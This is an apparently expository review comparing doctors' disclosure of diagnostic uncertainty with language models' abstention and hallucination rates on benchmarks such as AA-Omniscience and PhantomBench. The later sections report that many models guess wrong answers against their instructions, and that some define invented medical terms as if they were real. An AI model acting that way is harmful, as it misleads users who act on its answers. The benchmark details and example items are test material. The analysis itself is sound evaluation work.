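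Experience seems to help doctors cope with uncertainty. *Learning to navigate uncertainty in primary care*, a research review, reports a study of 594 trainees in general practice who became less anxious about uncertainty and less reluctant to disclose it as they progressed through training. Trainees also gain knowledge over that period, so some may have had fewer doubts to disclose. In a Finnish survey described by Alam and colleagues, 54% of experienced GPs tolerated uncertainty well, compared with 26% of recently qualified ones.

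In 2015, Alam and colleagues searched 16 databases for research on how GPs manage diagnostic uncertainty and found ten studies, only one of which evaluated a training program. The program brought American primary care clinicians together in small groups to discuss cases they were unsure about. Organizers approached 30 sites, of which 14 held an introductory meeting and 11 still had regular groups by the summer of 2006, with 98 clinicians taking part. Participants liked the program, but the study didn't test whether it helped their patients.

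Emergency doctors often send patients home after ruling out the most dangerous causes of their symptoms but without finding the real one. *Communicating Diagnostic Uncertainty at Emergency Department Discharge* (Rising, Cameron and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial of more direct training in how to tell patients this. Residents practiced the conversations with feedback until they met a set standard. Those who trained first were much more likely to meet the standard than those still waiting to train. But the researchers scored them in simulated conversations, where residents knew what the test was about and had no other patients waiting.

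Clinicians who do better in simulations do not always do better with real patients. Curtis, Back and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 472 American residents and trainee nurse practitioners to usual education or to workshops on talking with seriously ill patients, whose futures are often uncertain. Patients and families rated the trained group's communication no better than the other group's, and the trained group's patients reported slightly more symptoms of depression. This evidence is indirect because the workshops covered much more than uncertainty. The Dutch antibiotic trial did find a clear change in what doctors did with real patients, but its training was much narrower. It covered one kind of illness, one common decision, and a conversation the GPs could use the same day.

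## How often clinicians say they do not know

Training trials can show whether doctors can learn to talk about uncertainty, but not how often they ordinarily do. Doctors' own reports are a weak guide, because people don't notice or remember everything they say, so researchers have recorded consultations. In some of these studies doctors hardly ever say "I don't know", and in others they express uncertainty in most visits. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers chose to count.

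### Actors with unexplained symptoms

In a 2007 American study, Epstein and colleagues sent actors on two unannounced visits to each of 100 doctors. The actors described either chest pain typical of acid reflux or vaguer chest pain with no clear explanation. They said they were worried that it might be "something serious", and raised this worry 613 times in all.

Doctors acknowledged the concern 40% of the time, asked more clinical questions 17% of the time and expressed empathy 6% of the time, according to *Physicians should empathize with patients who are worried*, a US government summary of the study. Expressions of uncertainty such as "I don't know" were the least common response, according to *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*, a research review by Cox, Miller and colleagues (2021), so they must have occurred less than 6% of the time.

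The rate is low, but half of the scenarios gave doctors little reason for doubt. It also covers only replies to the actor's worry, so it could leave out a doctor who said later in the visit that the cause was unclear.

Seaburn and colleagues used similar actors in an earlier study of 23 doctors. They classed ten as "high partnering", because they tended to acknowledge that the symptoms were ambiguous and asked what the patient thought. The other 13, who gave "usual care", tended to offer a diagnosis earlier and often denied the ambiguity, fitting unclear symptoms to a clear explanation. Slate's *Doctors hate ambiguity* (2015) reports that doctors in this study ignored the ambiguity 22% of the time. Those who acknowledged it almost always added an instruction about what to do next.

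The split between ten and 13 describes the doctors' general style, so it doesn't mean that they admitted uncertainty in 43% of visits. With only 23 doctors, the proportions could easily be different elsewhere.

### Recordings of real visits

Doctors appear more open about uncertainty in recordings of visits with real patients. For *Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters* (2000), Gordon and colleagues taped visits to 43 doctors at an American veterans' clinic. (Dahm and colleagues list 43 patients for this study, but its abstract gives 216.) Doctors expressed uncertainty in 71% of the visits. The researchers counted only direct, unambiguous statements such as "I don't know" or "It's not clear".

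Doctors who described themselves as reluctant to disclose uncertainty disclosed it less often. Doctors also expressed more uncertainty to patients who had more education, wanted more information or asked more questions. A patient who asks few questions may therefore hear less about a doctor's doubts than someone with the same illness who asks more.

*Communicating uncertainties when disclosing diagnostic test results for (Alzheimer's) dementia* (Visser, Pelt and colleagues, 2019) found a similar rate at eight Dutch memory clinics. The researchers recorded 22 specialists explaining test results to 78 patients, and the specialists expressed uncertainty in 57 of the consultations (73%). They were most often uncertain about the diagnosis or the cause of the symptoms, and next most often about how the illness would develop. Patients or their relatives prompted 37% of the 115 expressions of uncertainty.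 Unlike at the veterans' clinic, doctors' own attitudes to uncertainty made no apparent difference, though 22 doctors is a small sample for detecting one.

Tai-Seale, Stults and colleagues (2011) counted by topic instead of by visit. In 385 videotaped primary care visits by patients over 65, doctors expressed uncertainty in 11.7% of the topics discussed and patients in 20.2%. These doctors may have been about as open as those in the study that found 71%, because a visit covers several topics. If doctors had an independent 11.7% chance of expressing uncertainty on each topic, they would do so at least once in 53% of visits with six topics and 71% of visits with ten.

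### "I don't know" in fertility clinics

In *Saying “I Don’t Know”*, Menichetti, Gerwing and colleagues (2021) counted how often doctors at Italian fertility clinics said "non lo so" ("I don't know") or close variants such as "we don't know". In videos of 20 consultations with couples, about 15 hours in total, ten doctors used these phrases 82 times. The median was 2.5 per visit, and one visit had 15. Every first visit had at least two, but some follow-up visits had none.

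People often say "I don't know" in conversation for other reasons, for example to hesitate or to avoid disagreeing. Menichetti and colleagues cite a study of everyday talk in which only 7.6% of 210 uses expressed a real lack of knowledge. The fertility doctors nearly always meant it:

| What the doctor was doing | Times |
|---|---|
| Stating an outright lack of knowledge | 49 |
| Marking doubt about something they were saying or doing | 17 |
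| Getting information from the patient | 7 |
| Managing the relationship, for example by not taking a position | 6 |
| Managing the conversation, for example by hesitating | 3 |

Of these 82 statements, 40 concerned practical matters such as costs, waiting times and paperwork, 13 concerned personal matters, and only 29 concerned medical questions. Seven of the 29 were about causes, such as why none of a patient's ten fertilized eggs had developed into an embryo. A doctor said "I don't know" about the cause of a problem roughly once every two hours of consultation, less often than about costs. The resident's "I don't know" about the creatinine is of this rarer kind.

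The researchers also excluded some clear admissions from the count, such as "we cannot know" and "it is impossible to know this in advance", which doctors may well use when nobody has the answer.

Fertility doctors may be more open about not knowing than doctors in other fields. Their patients tend to be well informed, and treatment often fails for reasons no one can identify. Couples had raised the topic in 14 of the 29 medical cases. One man finished his doctor's sentence with "you don't know", and she agreed. The doctors had also consented to filming, and seven of the ten were women. The women used the phrase more often than the men (a median of 4 times per visit, compared with 1.5), but with only three men in the study, that difference could reflect their individual habits.

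### Why the figures vary

Suppose a doctor tells a patient with a cough, "I think it's probably a virus, though it could be early pneumonia. I don't know how long the cough will last." A researcher counting the phrase "I don't know" would find one admission, about how long the cough will last. A researcher counting hedges would find three: "I think", "probably" and "could". A researcher looking for specific doubts about the diagnosis would find the possible pneumonia, which is what the patient most needs to know about.

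A doctor can also disclose a doubt without hedging or saying "I don't know". A patient who hears "We need an X-ray to see whether your foot is broken" learns exactly what is uncertain.

The figures are highest in studies that count hedges. *Modes of Interaction in Naturally Occurring Medical Encounters With General Practitioners*, a study of ten British consultations, found up to 30 expressions of uncertainty from the GP in a single visit. One example is "I think you do need something for your chest, actually", in which the GP sounds fairly sure. Menichetti and colleagues cite a study of 29 simulated genetic counseling sessions that found 1,207 expressions of uncertainty, about 42 per session.

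Researchers disagree about which words are hedges. Khazen, Sullivan and colleagues analyzed 28 urgent care visits in the Boston area for *Anatomy of diagnosis in a clinical encounter* (2022) and reported that doctors often acknowledged uncertainty. They counted "I think" and "suspect" as expressing uncertainty but "probably" as expressing certainty, whereas the British study treated "probably" as uncertain. Visser and colleagues counted any stated risk as uncertainty, such as a 50% chance of developing dementia, though a doctor may be quite sure of that figure and still not know what will happen to the patient.

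How certain doctors sound also depends on when in the visit they speak. In ten of the 28 urgent care visits, doctors sounded unsure early on and more certain later. One doctor first told a patient with a swollen toe that it was most likely gout, then gave that diagnosis more firmly at the end. A doctor who thinks aloud during the examination will sound less certain than one who reaches the same diagnosis silently.

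Studies that measure how fully doctors explain their reasoning tend to find that they explain little of it. Cox and colleagues describe an American study by Robins and colleagues of 263 recorded visits to 33 doctors. On average, the doctors spent less than 1% of the visit explaining how they reached a diagnosis, including how they told possible conditions apart. This figure leaves out a brief "I'm not sure" and includes explanations of diagnoses the doctor was sure about.

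| Study | Setting and sample | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | 100 American primary care doctors, visited by actors | "I don't know" and similar replies to a patient's worry | Least common reply, under 6% |
| Seaburn and colleagues | 23 American primary care doctors, visited by actors | General style with unclear symptoms | 10 "high partnering", 13 "usual care" |
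| Gordon and colleagues | 43 doctors and 216 patients at a veterans' clinic | Direct statements of uncertainty | 71% of visits |
| Visser and colleagues | 22 specialists and 78 patients at Dutch memory clinics | Any stated uncertainty, including risks | 73% of consultations |
| Tai-Seale and colleagues | 385 primary care visits by patients over 65 | Topics with any expressed uncertainty | 11.7% of topics |
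| Menichetti and colleagues | 10 doctors in 20 Italian fertility consultations | "I don't know" and close variants | Median of 2.5 per visit |
| *Modes of Interaction* | 10 British GP consultations | Direct and indirect expressions | Up to 30 by the GP in one visit |
| Robins and colleagues | 33 American primary care doctors, 263 visits | Time spent explaining diagnostic reasoning | Under 1% of the visit |

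No single rate can summarize these results, because many of the studies did not clearly define uncertainty. Only eight of the 19 primary care studies that Dahm and colleagues reviewed defined uncertainty or its expression. Cox and colleagues found no clear definition of diagnostic uncertainty in any of the 16 studies they reviewed.

### Whether confidence follows accuracy

Doctors can admit doubt only if they feel it, so it matters whether they feel less sure when they are more likely to be wrong. Meyer and colleagues (2013) tested this with 118 American specialists in internal medicine. Each diagnosed four case vignettes, two easier and two harder. The doctors received each case in stages, first the patient's history, then the examination, then the test results. After each stage they gave up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

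The doctors got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If we read 6.4 as a 64% chance of being right, a doctor who gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one would expect to gain 0.28 points by answering a harder case. At 5.8% accuracy, the doctor would lose 0.88 points on average.

The doctors did ask for more reference materials on the harder cases. But the more confident they were, the fewer extra tests they requested, so misplaced confidence could stop a doctor from finding the error.

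The 5.8% comes from two vignettes chosen for their difficulty, so it is a poor measure of how often doctors are wrong in practice. Using difficult cases also widens the gap between confidence and accuracy, because people tend to give ratings near the middle of a scale, and a middling rating is far too high for cases that almost everyone gets wrong.

Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, later found a milder version of the same pattern. They asked Dutch medical students starting their hospital training to diagnose chest X-rays, choosing from five options.

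| Study and cases | Correct | Confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues, easier | 55.3% | 7.2 |
| Meyer and colleagues, harder | 5.8% | 6.4 |
| Staal and colleagues, easy | 65% | 6.3 |
| Staal and colleagues, difficult | 40% | 5.4 |

The students were well calibrated on the easy X-rays and overconfident by about 14 points on the difficult ones. The test had only two difficult X-rays, so this result is tentative. Students who had first practiced on 20 other X-rays and learned whether they were right got 65% correct overall, compared with 49% for those who had no feedback. Feedback also brought confidence closer to accuracy, but not on the difficult X-rays.

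In a 2025 study of physiotherapists, *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies*, 94.5% chose the same diagnosis for an easy case of back pain, and average confidence was 75.7 out of 100. At most 44.1% agreed on a diagnosis for a medium case, and at most 41.7% for a difficult one. If each case had one right answer, accuracy can't have been higher than those figures, but average confidence was about 62 on both. The physiotherapists may have been too cautious on the easy case and were too confident on the other two.

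*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, a study of skin conditions, suggests that doctors can be overconfident because they need the same knowledge to recognize a wrong diagnosis as to make the right one. A doctor who has never learned about a rare disease won't notice its signs, and may feel sure of a common diagnosis that fits most of the symptoms. If so, overconfidence would be hard to correct by telling doctors to be humble.

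Too little confidence is also a problem. A doctor who doubts a correct diagnosis may order unnecessary tests and delay treatment, according to *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*.

### Patients who go home with a symptom for a diagnosis

Medical records offer indirect evidence on a much larger scale. When a doctor discharges a patient from an emergency department with a diagnosis of "chest pain", the diagnosis repeats the patient's complaint without naming a cause. Wen, Espinola and colleagues (2015), in *Do Emergency Department Patients Receive a Pathological Diagnosis?*, used a national American survey to measure how often this happens to adults who come in with chest pain, abdominal pain or a headache and then go home. Each record listed up to three diagnoses, and they classed the patient's diagnosis as symptom-only if none of these named a disease.

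| Complaint | Symptom-only in 1993 | Symptom-only in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 37% | 48% |
| Abdominal pain | 21% | 34% |
| Headache | 26% | 30% |
| All three | 28% | 37% |

Wen and colleagues expected better tests to lower these figures, but the figures rose. Doctors in American emergency departments evidently leave the diagnosis open for a large minority of these patients.

The records don't show what the doctor told the patient. A patient whose record lists only "abdominal pain" may have heard "I don't know what's causing this", "it's probably gastritis", or nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest other reasons for recording only a symptom, such as a belief that this is easier to defend in court or justifies a higher bill. Some doctors may also stop looking once they have ruled out the dangerous causes.

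The reverse error is also possible, because a doctor who writes "gastritis" may be guessing, and the record will look the same as one for a confirmed diagnosis. The rate of symptom-only diagnoses could therefore be higher or lower than the rate at which doctors were unsure.

How researchers group diagnosis codes can change the result. Al-Mashat, Lindskou and colleagues (2022), in *Assessed and discharged*, studied 79,341 contacts with Danish emergency departments, excluding injuries. Of patients who stayed less than four hours, 67% had a non-specific diagnosis, compared with 49% of those who stayed between four and 24 hours. "Non-specific" combined codes for symptoms and signs with codes for "other factors", a broad category that can include check-ups and observation. The whole difference came from the "other factors" codes, since symptom codes made up 28.5% of the shorter stays and 30.1%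 of the longer ones. The difference therefore does not show that doctors resolve more doubts when they have more time.

Doctors who left the diagnosis open had not usually missed something deadly. Among patients with shorter stays, 0.8% of those with a symptom code died within 30 days, compared with 1.3% of all patients.

Patients admitted to the hospital are more likely to get a specific diagnosis. In *Frequency and predictors of unspecific medical diagnoses in the emergency department*, 14.6% of 686 patients admitted to internal medicine wards had an unspecific diagnosis. These patients were probably sicker, with clearer signs of disease, so the lower figure doesn't mean their doctors were more willing to guess.

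### The missing denominator

To judge how candid doctors are, we need to know how often they were unsure as well as how often they said so. Suppose doctors express uncertainty in 10 of 100 visits. If they felt unsure in 12 visits, they kept quiet in 2 of them, but if they felt unsure in 60, they kept quiet in 50. We can't tell from recordings alone how often doctors felt unsure, so a low rate of admission doesn't by itself prove that they are hiding their uncertainty.

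We can learn more from a high rate. If the doctors at the veterans' clinic meant what they said, they were unsure in at least 71% of visits and hid all their doubts in at most 29%. They could still have mentioned one doubt and hidden another in the same visit. At the memory clinics, specialists expressed no uncertainty in 21 consultations, but 19 of the 78 patients turned out to have normal cognition. Specialists expressed uncertainty less often to these patients than to those with mild cognitive impairment, whose future is hard to predict, so they may sometimes have expressed none because the results were clear.

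The studies with actors come closest to supplying the denominator, because the researchers wrote ambiguity into the script and so knew that a careful doctor had reason to be unsure. They did not know whether each doctor felt unsure, and the vignette experiments suggest that doctors can feel confident about cases they get wrong. Some of the 13 "usual care" doctors may have hidden their doubts, perhaps for fear of looking incompetent, and encouraging candor could help them. Others may have believed the explanation they gave, and they would need to find out that they were wrong before such encouragement could help.

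Interviews provide some direct evidence of concealment, because doctors can say what they were thinking. Cox and colleagues describe a study of 11 New Zealand GPs, some of whom gave patients with back pain a definite diagnosis, such as muscle strain, without necessarily believing it. Dahm and colleagues report another study, in which American pediatric clinicians said they did not always share everything they were unsure about, such as a long list of possible diagnoses. Withholding such a list can be reasonable if most of the diagnoses on it are very unlikely. Neither study can show how often clinicians do these things.

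Researchers could get both numbers by recording a visit and then privately asking the doctor how sure he or she had been. *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine*, a research review, describes a study that interviewed GPs immediately after they had seen patients with unexplained symptoms, but it did so to learn why they ordered laboratory tests. Doctors might not say honestly how sure they had been, and knowing they would be asked might make them more open with the patient. The comparison is easier with language models, as the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues showed.

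## How often language models abstain

To measure how often a language model abstains, researchers can ask it thousands of questions with known answers, then count how many it failed to get right and how many of those it abstained on. Most models still guess on most of the questions they can't get right. But models differ greatly, and as of late 2026 two of Google's models almost never guess wrongly.

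### What researchers ask and what counts as abstaining

Some tests use questions that have an answer the model may not have learned, such as the county where an old court case took place. Others use questions that nobody can answer, or that lack a necessary detail. Still others use questions about an invented disease or conference. A model that declined everything would get a perfect score on unanswerable or invented questions, so those tests also need some answerable questions.

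A grader, usually another language model, then decides whether each reply is an abstention, which is hard when the reply is hedged. The grading instructions for AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, use the example of who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The right answer is Carl Ginet. If a model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grader should mark the question as not attempted, even though the reply includes the right name. A hedged reply that named only Ginet would probably count as correct, so two equally uncertain models can get different abstention rates because they phrase their replies differently.

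### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, created AA-Omniscience. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, it narrowed a question about which case addressed "remoteness of damage in contract law" to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The system also tried the questions on leading models to make sure the questions were hard enough, so the results don't measure how often a chatbot misleads people in everyday use.

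Models answer from memory, without web search. They are told to give only the answer and told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. They aren't told how many points they lose for an error, so this is not an open rubric, but a model that guesses is still going against its instructions.

The grader marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The main score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index and the company now calls the net score, is

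index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions.

This is an error penalty of 1, with a correctness threshold of 50%. A model that answers everything and gets half of it right scores 0, and so does a model that declines everything. The benchmark also has a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially right + abstained).

The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, after excluding the questions it got right.

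### Few errors and a high hallucination rate

On the current board, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. It abstained or was partially right on the other 9%. That makes 21% it did not get right, and 12 is about 57% of 21. (The published figures are rounded, so the true hallucination rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

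Fable 5.2 gives wrong answers to 12% of these questions. Among the questions it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer 57% of the time instead of abstaining. A model that knows a lot can make few errors overall and still guess on most of the questions it can't answer.

A high hallucination rate doesn't always mean a model guesses too much. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 75% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions. With an error penalty of 1, it should answer all of them, and it will get about 75 right and 25 wrong. Its index will be about 50, far better than the 0 it would get for abstaining, but its hallucination rate will be 100% because it never declined. A model can also get a low rate without knowing much. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 1%, from a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B.

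The company also includes the benchmark in its Intelligence Index, a combined score for ranking models. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the total, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. The index therefore gives some credit for abstaining, unlike most of the leaderboards that Kalai and colleagues examined. But the formula can lower a model's total when it gives a right answer instead of abstaining. A model with 79% right, 12% wrong and 9% abstained earns 7.9 points for accuracy and 2.14 for its hallucination rate, or 10.04 in all. If it then answers one more question in every hundred correctly instead of abstaining, it earns 8.0 points for accuracy, but its hallucination rate rises to 60% (12 out of 20), which earns only 2.0. The total falls to 10.00, although the model has made no new errors. The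 net score would rise by a point.

### From November 2025 to the current board

When Artificial Analysis launched its AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. They were Claude 4.1 Opus, which led with 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. One model attempted 42% of the questions, and the other 35 each attempted at least 65%. GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, answered 39% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%.

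Scores on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* then rose quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33 in March 2026. Claude Fable 5 had reached 43 by August, and in September GPT-6 Astra led with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

In October the company replaced the questions with the 3,000 in version 1.1. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected questions with errors, and added new ones. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new version, so easier questions can't explain the current top score of 67, though the corrections may have helped the strongest models a little. The company had also changed the grading model in August, but this had only a small effect on most models' Intelligence Index scores, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

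The published accuracy and index are enough to calculate the breakdown of each model's replies. Each row in this table shows a model that was at or near the top at the time.

| Version and date | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| 1, March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
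| 1, August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 63% |
| 1, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| 1.1, late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

On version 1, the share of right answers nearly doubled between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, while the share of wrong answers fell only from 31% to 24%. Most of the rise in the index therefore came from the increase in right answers. The newer Claude models did not abstain more often on the questions they failed to get right, and Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to a larger share of such questions than Claude 4.1 Opus did. However, a stronger model misses different questions, and it may have had better grounds for answering them.

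Hallucination rates fell, by contrast, among Google's models. On the March board, the rate was 91% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 50% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both have a rate of 4%. The size of the last drop is uncertain because the questions changed, but that change is very unlikely to explain a drop of 46 points.

Such a low rate could mean that the Gemini 4 models decline too much. Fable 5.2 holds the top three net scores on the current board, the lowest of which is 64, so neither Gemini model can have scored above 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, their accuracy is at most about 66%. They must therefore have abstained, or given a partial answer, on at least a third of the questions, compared with 9% for Fable 5.2.

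Which model is better depends on the error penalty. If one of the Gemini models is right on 60% of the questions, and so wrong on about 1.6%, it scores 58 at a penalty of 1, compared with 67 for Fable 5.2. At a penalty of 3, Gemini scores 55 and Fable 43. Fable is the better choice for someone who can easily check the answers, but Gemini is probably better for someone who can't and would act on a wrong answer.

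Developers could raise their models' scores by training on the published questions, but there is little sign of this. When version 1.1 came out, the company compared the net scores of 86 models on its public and private questions. The two scores differed by only 0.2 points on average.

### Unanswerable questions and reasoning

AA-Omniscience contains only questions that have answers, while AbstentionBench draws on twenty datasets that include questions with no known answer, missing details or false premises. In its 2025 results, larger models were not much better than smaller ones at declining to answer such questions, and models became worse at it after being trained to reason step by step. Shi and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning on maths problems nearly eliminated abstention.

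The evidence on size has held up fairly well. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models knew more of the answers on AA-Omniscience but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. The evidence on reasoning is now more mixed. The March 2026 board lists many models twice, once answering directly and once after writing out their reasoning. These are their hallucination rates, as Artificial Analysis defines them:

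| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 90% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93% | 82% |
| GLM-5 | 44% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 65% |
| GLM-4.6 | 66% | 95% |

Reasoning lowered the rate in the first five models and raised it in the last three. The rates for GLM-4.6 and GLM-5, which come from the same developer, changed in opposite directions, so the effect seems to depend on how a company trains its models to reason. These results are compatible with AbstentionBench, which compared models before and after reasoning training, whereas a model here may have had that training even when it answers directly. The questions also differ, and reasoning can help a model recall a fact but can't supply a detail missing from the question.

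More reasoning can also turn abstentions into guesses. When GPT-5.2's reasoning effort was raised from medium to the highest setting, it got about 6 more questions right in every hundred and 7 more wrong. Its index fell by a point, but scoring by accuracy alone would have shown a clear improvement.

### Invented diseases and conferences

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested whether models abstain when asked about things that don't exist. They made up terms by swapping and blending words from real ones, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They made up event names in a similar way, such as a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They then searched 3.4 billion documents and threw out any phrase that appeared even once, which left 62,411 invented concepts, many of them medical.

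In this benchmark, the hallucination rate is the share of all replies that did not abstain. It can't be compared with the rate on AA-Omniscience, because that rate leaves out right answers. The table shows this benchmark's rate by type of question, for a sample of about 1,000 invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
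| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9% | 67% | 43% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 33% | 12% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely accepted that a term existed when asked directly, but it explained the meaning of 42% of the terms. For at least a third of the terms, it therefore defined something whose existence it would have doubted or denied if asked. Nguyen and colleagues found similar failures in smaller models, which carried signs that a question was unanswerable but answered it anyway. People seldom ask a chatbot whether a disease exists before asking how to treat it, so the higher figures probably better reflect what a confused user would see.

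Claude 3.5 Haiku's default circuit made it decline when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. The invented terms in PhantomBench may get past that kind of check because most of their parts are familiar, which could also make some of the answers reasonable. For example, a doctor might well take the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" to mean a rash caused by levamisole, a real drug that can affect the skin. A model that did the same would count as hallucinating.

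Of the six models that Jung and Gonen ran on the full benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B had the lowest hallucination rates, at 7.3% and 9.1%. Gemma 3 12B had the highest, at 73.3%. But the best models also tended to abstain more on common, real concepts, so their low rates came partly from a general tendency to abstain. Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen 3 family, rates mostly fell as size increased up to 14 billion parameters, then rose again at 32 billion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama also defined more invented terms than the 8-billion-parameter one.

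Reasoning models did badly on every question except whether the concept existed. But for one, GPT-OSS 20B, raising the reasoning effort from low to medium cut the rate on questions about meaning from 55% to 41%. The comparison is imperfect because the model often ran out of space before finishing at medium effort, and Jung and Gonen counted only finished replies.

Results on invented concepts, such as entermolecule chemistry, may carry over to rare real ones. Across eight models, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated closely with those on rare real concepts (0.78, where 1 is perfect) but only weakly with those on common ones (0.31). Models may therefore behave similarly when a patient asks about a very rare disease, though the correlation doesn't show that the abstention rates are equal.

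### Errors inside abstentions and long answers

An abstention can still contain false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that their grader had counted as abstentions and found false or invented details in 11 of them. When they asked about the location of the fictional "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B correctly replied that no such event seemed to be well documented. It then falsely claimed that a train derailment in Atlanta had grounded a Delta plane.

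Longer answers need a different measure, because one answer may contain dozens of claims. OpenAI tested GPT-5 and several other models of that period on LongFact and FActScore, which check the individual claims in long answers. With web browsing off, hallucination rates ranged from 0.8% to 37.7%, depending on the model and the test. These rates are a poor measure of abstention, because a model can lower its rate by leaving out the details it is least sure of, without ever writing "I don't know".

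### What web search changes

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, which none of these tests allowed. Search should help most when the answer exists but the model hasn't learned it. Jung and Gonen noticed that search also often helps chatbots decline questions about invented concepts, probably because finding nothing strongly suggests that the concept doesn't exist.

A model with a search tool still has to know what to search for. The launch article for AA-Omniscience gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in AI software stands for Model Context Protocol. A model that expands it as "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing. Rare terms are harder than invented ones, because a search may return a few pages that mention the term without answering the question, and the model can then base a guess on them. Search may also help less in languages other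 than English, and some hospitals will not allow it for privacy reasons.

A search can't supply a urine measurement that nobody took, so a model with web access still has to recognize when an answer isn't available.

### Similar accuracy, different restraint

Models with almost the same accuracy can differ enormously in how often they abstain. These pairs are from the March 2026 board, where all models answered the same version of AA-Omniscience:

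| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (high) | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (max) | 40% | 28% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 41% | 49% | 11% |
| GLM-5 (reasoning) | 27% | 25% | 48% |
| GLM-4.6 (reasoning) | 27% | 69% | 4% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (reasoning) | 17% | 22% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18% | 68% | 15% |

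GLM-4.6 gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as GLM-5 but no more correct ones. GPT-4.1 mini gave three times as many wrong answers as Claude 4.5 Haiku. In both pairs, the share of correct answers was at most one percentage point higher for the model that guessed more, which suggests that a model doesn't have to guess more to be useful.

The comparison makes the cautious models look slightly better than they are, because abstaining can hide some of what a model knows, as it did for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. GLM-5 may therefore know more than GLM-4.6 and be withholding some right answers. But it would have to withhold a great many before GLM-4.6 became the better choice for anyone who wants to avoid being misled.

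## Models and clinicians on similar medical tasks

Researchers have mostly studied doctors in conversation with patients but tested models on trivia questions, so their figures don't show which would decline to answer more often on the same question. Two studies from 2026 gave doctors and models the same medical task and let both decline. In one, the doctors and models graded exam answers, and in the other, they diagnosed difficult scans. Other studies tested only models, but on medical questions where a careful doctor would hesitate.

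### When the right option is missing

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on multiple-choice questions in which the right answer had been replaced with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". The questions came from Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), American licensing exams (MedQA) and the JAMA Clinical Challenges. The JAMA questions, which were the hardest, describe a complicated real patient and ask, "What would you do next?"

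On the JAMA cases, with three wrong options remaining, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% and "I need assistance" 20%. Picking at random among four options would select each one 25% of the time. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, chose "None of the above" 30% of the time, and all four Gemma 3 models chose it less often than chance.

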